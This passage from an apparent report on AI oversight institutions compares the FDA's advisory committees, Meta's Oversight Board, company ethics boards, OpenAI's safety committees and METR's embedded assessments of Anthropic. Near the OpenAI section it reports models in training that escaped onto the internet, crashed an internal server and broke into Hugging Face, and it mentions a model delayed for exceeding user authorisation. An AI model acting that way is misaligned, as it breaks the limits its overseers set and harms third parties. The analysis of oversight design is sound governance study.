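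Researchers have suggested that the FDA publish criteria for when a drug must go to a committee, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The public could then see when the agency had skipped a meeting that its own rules required. A stronger rule already applied to withdrawals under the accelerated route at the time of Makena's case, because the regulation required a committee at any hearing the manufacturer obtained.

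A right to request a meeting would have helped Sydnexis, but it would not have affected an approval like aducanumab's, because the company was getting what it wanted and had no reason to ask for another vote. Someone else, such as the committee's own members or a patient group, would have needed the power to call one.

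## Meta's Oversight Board, which decides single cases and advises on policy

Unlike the FDA's advisory committees, which the agency consults when it chooses, Meta's Oversight Board picks its own cases, mostly from appeals by users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on whether a particular post stays up are binding, and Meta has promised to carry them out. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta may refuse these recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days.

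### How the Board works

Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta is the only funder. It pays into an irrevocable trust and can't take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years. Members serve fixed terms, and Meta says it cannot fire them. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), by a founding member, explains that Meta chose many of the first members but the Board now recruits its own. On paper, the Board's 20 members hold much more secure positions than the UN Ombudsperson.

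Users who have exhausted Meta's internal appeals can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals that year, eight of them from Meta. The Board issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. It can help everyone else who appeals only by persuading Meta to change how it treats all users.

In 31 of those 65 decisions, Meta changed its mind about the post after the Board selected the case but before the Board ruled. Meta evidently corrects some mistakes once it knows that outsiders will review them.

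The Board's power to bind Meta comes from a charter that Meta accepted voluntarily. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one". The Board reports that Meta has kept its promise to follow them anyway. But Meta agreed to be bound only on decisions the size of restoring or removing one post, which is a minor burden for the company. Its compliance with those rulings doesn't show that it would obey a binding order to rebuild a product.

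### A fake video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes what happened next.

Six users reported the post, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Another system put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta could automatically label AI-generated still images but not videos. Videos got a label only if the person posting them disclosed using AI or Meta's in-house policy team intervened. One of the six users appealed to the Board, complaining about "terrorism acts" and apparently unaware that the video was fake.

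After the Board took the case, Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. It said that the video did not risk imminent physical harm and that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for offences such as misrepresenting their identity, which also removed the page and the video.

On 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post and long after the twelve-day war had ended, the Board ruled that Meta should have given the video its "High Risk AI" label. By then the video was no longer up. The Board's earlier questions, which were neither a ruling nor a recommendation, had affected this page more than the binding decision did.

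The Board also made seven recommendations, and Meta answered them on 8 May, a day before the deadline. The answers come from Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026):

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | No further action |
| Find dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying on outside partners to flag it | Work Meta already does |
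| Show users where content came from whenever that information exists | Implementing in part |
| Invest in better detection of AI-generated images, audio and video | Implementing in part |
| Attach origin data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Implementing in part |
| Apply the "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Publish the penalties for users who fail to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

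The second answer is hard to reconcile with the case, in which Meta told the Board that no outside partner had flagged the video. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, replied that Meta's existing process depends too much on crises it can predict. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, he also complained that a few earlier recommendations had been under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years. Meta answered every recommendation within 60 days, as required, but it can meet that requirement by saying it is "assessing feasibility", which commits it to nothing and can continue indefinitely.

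### What the 75 per cent counts

Two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that, by the Board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". Mansour gives the same figure. The Board's own breakdown doesn't support that description.

The annual report put the figure at 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, and defined it to include work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. The detailed count, from August 2025, looks like this:

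| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, at once or after a feasibility assessment | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 | 8% |

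Only the first two rows, which total 107 recommendations or 34 per cent, show recommendations that Meta has demonstrably adopted in whole or in part. Adding the next two rows brings the total to 77 per cent, close to the published figure. The Board's five-year review gave 75 per cent a few months later. For the members' description to be right, the confirmed total would have had to more than double in that time. The members are almost certainly using the four-row total but describing it as if it covered only the first two rows. The confirmed total is growing, up from 75 recommendations in the previous annual report.

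A committee of Board members does the scoring, using both public and internal Meta data, according to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. A partial implementation counts as much towards the 75 per cent as a full one. In the Haifa case, at least four of Meta's seven answers could have counted towards it on the day Meta gave them.

By its own count in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta uses "implementing in part" to mean that it agrees with a recommendation's overall aim and has done, or will do, related work. It can then mark the recommendation complete without doing what the Board asked.

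Meta twice closed Board recommendations about CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow what spreads on Facebook, without providing the proof the Board had requested. The Board wanted Meta to move CrowdTangle's users quickly to a replacement, and asked for a list of the former users showing that at least 75 per cent had been admitted within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation as complete. The Board also asked for a survey showing that at least 75 per cent of researchers could do their work with the new tool. Meta pointed to its log of product updates and closed that recommendation too.

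It is still good practice to state in advance what will count as implementation, because outsiders can then see where the company fell short. Without such a test, an unfinished recommendation can look finished for a long time. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built one. In October 2026, after Meta had wrongly removed accounts of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and restricted the ad accounts of Brazil's president, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta still had no public metrics showing whether its enforcement worked.

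### Advice that reached more people than the rulings

Some of the Board's recommendations have reached far more people than a ruling on a single post would. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 on the Board's advice, and over 29 days that October Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. Following another recommendation, Meta lets people avoid a penalty the first time they break a less serious rule if they complete a short lesson. Nearly 3 million users started the lesson in three months of 2025, and most finished it.

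These figures show that Meta acted, but they are weaker evidence that users are better off. For instance, users may view a labelled video without noticing the label. The Board also credits itself with a 19.5 per cent rise in widely viewed posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", after Meta stopped removing such posts so readily. But the comparison runs into April 2025, and Meta had loosened its moderation generally that January, so the Board's advice may not explain the whole rise.

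### Refusals and shrinking funds

Meta made that January change without going through the Board. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped restrictions on statements such as calling gay people mentally ill. The Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and outside its regular procedure, TheWrap reported. In April 2025, the Board made 17 related recommendations, including one to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules on hateful conduct. Almost a year after Meta's first answer, its table still listed that recommendation under "assessing feasibility".

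Meta has also refused, according to the Oversight Board's recommendation tracker, to publish its list of "dangerous" organisations and individuals, whereas the UN publishes its sanctions list.

Meta consulted the Board before expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. Community Notes replaces fact-checking with corrections written by users. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, but advised Meta not to introduce the notes where they could themselves cause harm until it had shown that it could prevent that harm. Meta said in June 2026 that it would implement the advice in part. FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that by September Meta was planning tests in 16 Latin American countries and the Board was again warning of the risks.

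The Board's funding has become less certain. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly that year, signalled more cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases. In May the Board announced another $13 million to keep it running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026), citing Engadget, reports that Meta had transferred only half of its smaller 2028 contribution by the time of the announcement.

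An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it, so a board that wants to exist in three years has to think about the next payment while it writes its decisions. The Board shows no sign of having softened, and it has criticised Meta sharply since the cuts. Its remit has also grown, and in June 2026 it issued its first ruling on a permanent account ban. Still, Meta can reduce the oversight it gets by cutting the Board's funding, without overriding any of its decisions.

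### Should AI companies copy it?

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies before a disaster forces them to. They ask for irrevocable funding, and for members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can lose their seats only for cause. Each body would have a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act. It would publish its decisions with reasons, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

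They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board, but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms and shareholders can override it.

The two have a stake in the idea. The Board has sought work with AI companies, which would require changes to its governing documents, and Tolomia reports that Meta had not moved forward with this by May 2026. Their stake doesn't make the proposal wrong, and parts of it would transfer well. AI companies suspend accounts, and their chatbots refuse requests, often enough to produce a steady supply of complaints. A board could judge these against the company's published principles, make recommendations based on the worst cases, as Meta's board does, and correct mistakes easily.

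Releasing a frontier model is harder to reverse than removing a post. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, although the user may have missed the moment that mattered. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, people will keep their copies whatever a board later decides. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but can't undo what people have already done with it. The Board acts only after something has gone wrong, and even its expedited cases can take up to 30 days. If a company had 60 days to respond to a board's advice, it could release a model before explaining its decision.

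The review would therefore have to come before the release, and the company would have to respond to it before going ahead. The founding member writing in Just Security sees part of this problem and asks for a body that can anticipate risks instead of waiting for cases.

Evidence would be harder for an AI board to handle. Anyone can watch a disputed video and judge the Oversight Board's reasoning. The case for holding back a model may rest on unpublished tests, such as how well it breaks into computer systems, and a full account could help attackers. An AI board could publish a redacted decision, but the public would then have less information to judge the dispute if the company rejected it. The board would also depend on the company for the evidence. Meta answered all the Oversight Board's questions about the Haifa video, yet the Board still describes itself as reliant on Meta's cooperation.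 An AI board would need a right to documents and tests, or would have to work with outside assessors who have such access.

Such a board would also need rules that the company can't rewrite. Yoshino and Lemos accept a company's own standards for this purpose if it has committed to them in advance. But Meta rewrote its standards in January 2025. According to the Just Security article, Anthropic removed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards from its safety policy in February 2026, so a board charged with enforcing that commitment could no longer have done so. Yoshino and Lemos's alternative, international human rights law, is outside any company's control, but it offers little guidance on how much hacking ability is too much.

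A developer could lose far more by obeying a binding ruling against a release than Meta has lost by following 200-odd rulings on posts, so Meta's record is poor evidence that the developer would comply. A company might accept a weaker arrangement, in which the review board's objection delays a release until the company's directors have voted to override it and published their reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but it would have to do so before anyone could use the model.

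## Committees set up by technology companies: Google, Axon and OpenAI

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found only one company ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's. The others could only advise. Google dissolved its ethics board before it had advised on anything, and most members of Axon's resigned after the company announced a product they opposed. OpenAI has since given a committee the power to hold back a model, but most of its members also sit on the company's board of directors.

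### A council that lasted about a week

In spring 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of its AI. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Her positions on transgender rights angered many Google employees, and staff petitioned to have her removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

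Schuett and colleagues blame the council's failure on its appointments, and suggest that companies let a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. That might have produced a less divisive list, but Google could still have closed the council just as easily, because it had no charter to keep it going without the company's support and no pending cases that anyone would miss. Closing it brought Google some bad press, but keeping it would probably have done the company more harm.

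### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police. Its AI ethics board, set up in 2018, was a more serious effort. It published two annual reports and had staff support from an outside group, the Policing Project. The board held two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended.

In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and in early June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, a riskier version of the idea the board had rejected. According to Schuett and colleagues, the company had not consulted the board first. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon's chief executive put the project on hold.

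The resignations probably contributed to Axon's decision to pause, but many people outside the board were also attacking the plan, so nobody can say how much. Pausing was also fairly easy because Axon had announced a drone but not yet sold one. When three of the FDA's advisers resigned over aducanumab, the agency would have had to undo a legal approval to satisfy them, and it left the approval in place.

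Axon's board members won a pause, but it did not commit the company to abandoning the drone, and their board effectively ceased to exist in the process. Late in 2022 Axon created a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. If Axon revived the drone, the former members, who knew the arguments best, would no longer be there to advise it.

A threat to resign is most useful while the company can still back down quietly. After the company has announced a product, advisers can embarrass it by resigning, but they can do this only once. Advisers who expect to be overruled might do better to agree beforehand which decisions would make them resign, and to tell the company.

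### Making an override harder

Schuett and colleagues think a board with binding powers would reduce risk more than one without them, but they expect most companies to refuse to create a binding one. A board inside the company can hardly bind it, because management or the directors can disband the board. An outside board can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under that contract, so the company could still release the model and pay damages.

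They also suggest a compromise that lets the company's directors override the ethics board if they vote to do so by the same majority as the ethics board. Axon's advisers voted two to one against the drone trial. Under this rule, a company with nine directors would have needed six of them to go ahead, or all nine if the advisers had been unanimous. The rule gives more weight to advice when more of the advisers agree, and it makes the directors take responsibility for overriding it.

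It resembles the UN's reverse consensus but would probably be weaker, because nine directors of one company are more likely to agree than fifteen governments, especially if a founder chose the directors.

A board without legal power has to rely on pressure. It can publish its decision, members and employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can object. Schuett and colleagues add that companies should not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions, that a quorum set too high can stop a board from deciding anything, and that a board will be slow in an emergency if it can't call its own meetings.

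### Eight boards in ordinary organisations

Most review boards attract much less attention than Google's or Axon's. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked in organizations with an internal board that reviewed algorithms before or during use.

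Five of the boards could decide whether a project went ahead. All five were in health or finance, where staff are used to regulators and internal checks. The other three, at a government body, a technology company and a health organisation, could only advise. Interviewees said enforcement was a major challenge, especially where the board could not stop a project.

Giving reviewers power did not always cause long delays. At one financial firm, low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month, but one health organisation needed more than a year for tools connected to patients' electronic records. Many people still saw the reviews as a cost, and 13 of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

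None of the organisations had a clear threshold for success. Some counted reviews or registered tools, and one finance firm took the absence of public failures as a good sign. A board that catches a bad model early has little visible evidence of its success. Interviewees said staff in these roles were often among the first to be fired.

The study shows that ordinary organisations can operate with an internal veto, at least in industries where an outside regulator might otherwise step in. However, it is small and relies on practitioners' accounts of their own employers, and it does not show that the five boards with decision power prevented more harm than the three without.

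### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has two committees at different levels. One, the Safety Advisory Group, is made up of employees and works under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The group judges which dangers to prepare for, whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which management may reject.

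OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, also began as an advisory body, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024 and that it gained the authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI's wording was slightly vague, since it said the committee would exercise this authority "along with the full board".

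| Who | Power over a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Management |
| Management | Decides | The Safety and Security Committee, by requiring a delay or safeguards |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can hold the release back | Not publicly specified |

The Safety Advisory Group is an advisory body as this report uses the term, but the Safety and Security Committee has more than advisory power.

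In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had criticised the restructuring, examines each one. OpenAI's safety committee is now part of the Foundation's board. The committee's chair may observe meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

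Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* The important change is that OpenAI would now have to answer to two state attorneys general if it removed those powers. Before the agreements, it could presumably have rewritten the committee's role by itself. Google's council had no similar outside officials to protect its role.

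It is still unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval before it releases a model. The agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that it does. But under the agreements the committee also "may require" a halt, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it. OpenAI has not published the contract or said what it counts as a safety and security decision.

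### Reviewing a company from its own boardroom

When the attorneys general made their agreements, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board. Directors have better access to information than outside advisers and are harder for executives to ignore, but they also help set the company's strategy. Suppose the directors approve a plan that depends on launching a model in March, and in February the committee hears that the model's safeguards are weak. Three of its members would then have to judge, without regard to money, whether to disrupt a plan they had just approved for business reasons.

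The rule that only the mission counts is meant to solve this problem. It gives a director who wants a delay a good legal answer to impatient investors, but it can't stop the director from thinking about investors' interests. Not For Private Gain also points out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for overseeing the company.

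The agreements required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he is recusing himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

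The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company a year after the agreements. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The committee has changed more, because two of its members, including the chair, now have no seat on the board of the company they oversee. If the other three members have stayed, they are still the majority.

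### The delays that are publicly known

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had slowed a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

That is evidence that the committee has some effect. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the models, the reasons and the length of the delays remain secret. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks for delays only when management is likely to agree.

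On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced a third, better-known delay, saying it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was too prone to exceed what users had authorised. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News also reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Neither article describes a role for the committee. It may have had one, but the delay shows only that OpenAI can hold back its own models.

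The most serious known failure at OpenAI happened during training and testing, not in a release. In May 2026, models in training found a way onto the internet. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

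The harm happened during testing, so a committee that meets to approve launches would have acted too late. The remit of OpenAI's committee formally covers the development of models as well as their release. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether members knew about the earlier escapes. Part-time directors without their own staff depend on someone at the company to decide that an incident is worth reporting to them. In June, the employees closest to this incident did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

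The Safety Advisory Group's position is also less secure than it looks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain notes that the new policy omits the responsibilities the older framework gives the group. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new policy, but because of this omission the company could perhaps stop consulting the group without risking a penalty.

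### A review body that Google did not adopt

The most detailed recent plan for an advisory body in an AI company is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner drafted it in March 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and later published it on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

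The body would review contracts with military, intelligence and police agencies, not model releases. It would check that, under each contract, a person must exercise real control over every decision to use force, and AI must not search bulk data to profile people nobody has specifically identified as subjects of investigation. The body could not block a contract. Its only binding power would be over the company's own monitoring tools, which nobody could remove or weaken without the body's approval.

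Most of the clauses answer a way in which such bodies fail:

| Clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| At least four of the seven members come from AI research | The people who sell the contracts control the review |
| Two members come from the business that sells to governments, but can't review their own team's deals | The cloud business opposes the whole scheme, or approves its own work |
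| Sensitive contracts go to the body before the company signs | Advisers are consulted too late, as at Axon |
| A review takes ten business days, and the body can extend it by at most ten more | Reviews hold up sales for months, and the company loses patience |
| Only the Chief Scientist or the chief executive can override a finding, with written reasons | Someone lower down ignores it |
| A yearly report tells AI staff how many findings leadership overrode | Overrides stay secret |
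| Members who resign over a finding tell AI staff, without needing approval | Critics leave and nobody learns why |
| Sensitive new contracts wait if the body has fewer than four members | The company leaves seats empty |
| The company must give AI staff 30 days' notice before dissolving the body, and disclose its unresolved findings | The company scraps the body to bury its criticism |

If the body does not respond in time, the contract can go ahead. If it finds a breach, the contract has to wait until an executive either starts to fix the problem or explains in writing why the company will proceed anyway. Meta, by contrast, can act before it answers its Oversight Board. Turner's sequence could also work for releasing a model, though ten business days would be little time to check difficult safety tests.

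Turner's rule about empty seats is the cleverest part, because the company would lose business until it filled them. When the UN Ombudsperson's post stood empty, only petitioners lost out.

Turner had Google's history in mind when writing the rule on dissolution. In 2018, after employees protested, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Under the rule, Google would have had to give staff advance notice and a list of unresolved findings, which would have shown them which contracts were at stake. The rule would have made less difference to the 2019 council, which had no findings to disclose and collapsed publicly.

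### Would an internal count of overrides be enough?

The yearly report would go to employees, not to the public, and would give only numbers. Staff could learn that leadership had overridden three findings, but not what the findings said. A company lawyer would sit in on every discussion so that the records counted as privileged legal advice, which a court could not force the company to hand over. Turner presents this as an advantage, since the company could still choose to reveal records that helped its defence. It could also publish favourable findings and withhold the rest. A practitioner whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed had already complained that audits are of little use once legal privilege keeps them secret.

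Employee pressure has worked unevenly at Google. The company gave up a military contract in 2018 after staff protested. In 2026 about 250 employees signed a petition that Turner organised, and more than 600 signed a later letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, but the company made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Since the letter didn't stop the deal, a number in an annual report probably wouldn't have either. The framework does give staff a stronger form of pressure, because anyone assigned to a contract that leadership had pushed through could ask about its status and decline to work on it.

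According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google's leadership never evaluated the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked two senior policy staff to assess it, but they stopped replying. News of the Pentagon deal came out in late April. Turner wrote that under its terms Google "can't veto usage", as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. Turner then resigned. Like the resignations at Axon, this one drew attention to the decision, but Google kept the contract.

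The plan also depended heavily on the Chief Scientist, who would appoint the members and could remove any of them by giving the rest a written explanation. Turner trusted Jeff Dean, who then held the job, and suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Dean left in August 2026 to found a startup, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Turner had planned for such a departure. The body's chair would have inherited the Chief Scientist's powers under the framework, including the power to appoint members, and AI staff would have heard of the change within seven days. This would have protected the body from a hostile successor to Dean, but not from a Chief Scientist who turned against it while in the job.

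## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee depend on other people to tell them what the company's models are doing. One of those people could be an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who gets temporary access to a company's internal systems, documents or staff. Assessors check the company's safety claims about its models and report their findings, usually to the public as well as to the company. The company still decides whether to train, release or withdraw a model.

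### Checking the company's own argument

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California (METR 2026). In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In May it reviewed another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026).

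METR agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

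The first UN Ombudsperson disregarded allegations that governments would not support with evidence, and METR treated a safety claim by Anthropic similarly. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report and published a second review to cover the changes. Anthropic had released the model before the review, so the advice improved only the report. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

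### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much more to examine in its next project at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix dangers.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment by a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The benchmark scores included those of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse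 data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give the figures behind that estimate and some alternatives:

| Basis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
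| Anthropic's benchmark index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Employees' guesses about their own work, in informal polls | Up to 12 times |

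METR gave the polls very little weight because employees put little effort into answering them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The drop to 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not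 confident.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

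Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended them in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

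That is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have, because the withheld information could be dangerous. But the same argument could be used to withhold nearly everything a company would want to hide for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. They also cannot reanalyse the evidence, although METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

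A second team with the same access could check METR's judgement without publishing anything sensitive. If it reached 1.3 instead of 2, the public would learn how much the figure depended on the choice of assessor.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, while METR was at work, Anthropic published a risk report on the same subject. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also had the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that its researchers might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall.

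METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

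Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't outright false, but it left out the company's own doubt. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed that out. This is probably the clearest example so far of what access can add to a review of published documents.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a speed-up. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's assessors agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in a separate comment that the threshold looked already crossed, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential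 RSI in 2027*.

METR published both reports on 5 November. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The dates don't show that METR's work led to the statement. McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Anthropic's stated reason also differed from METR's concern, which was that models from July might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected to happen next.

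### Four assessors at OpenAI

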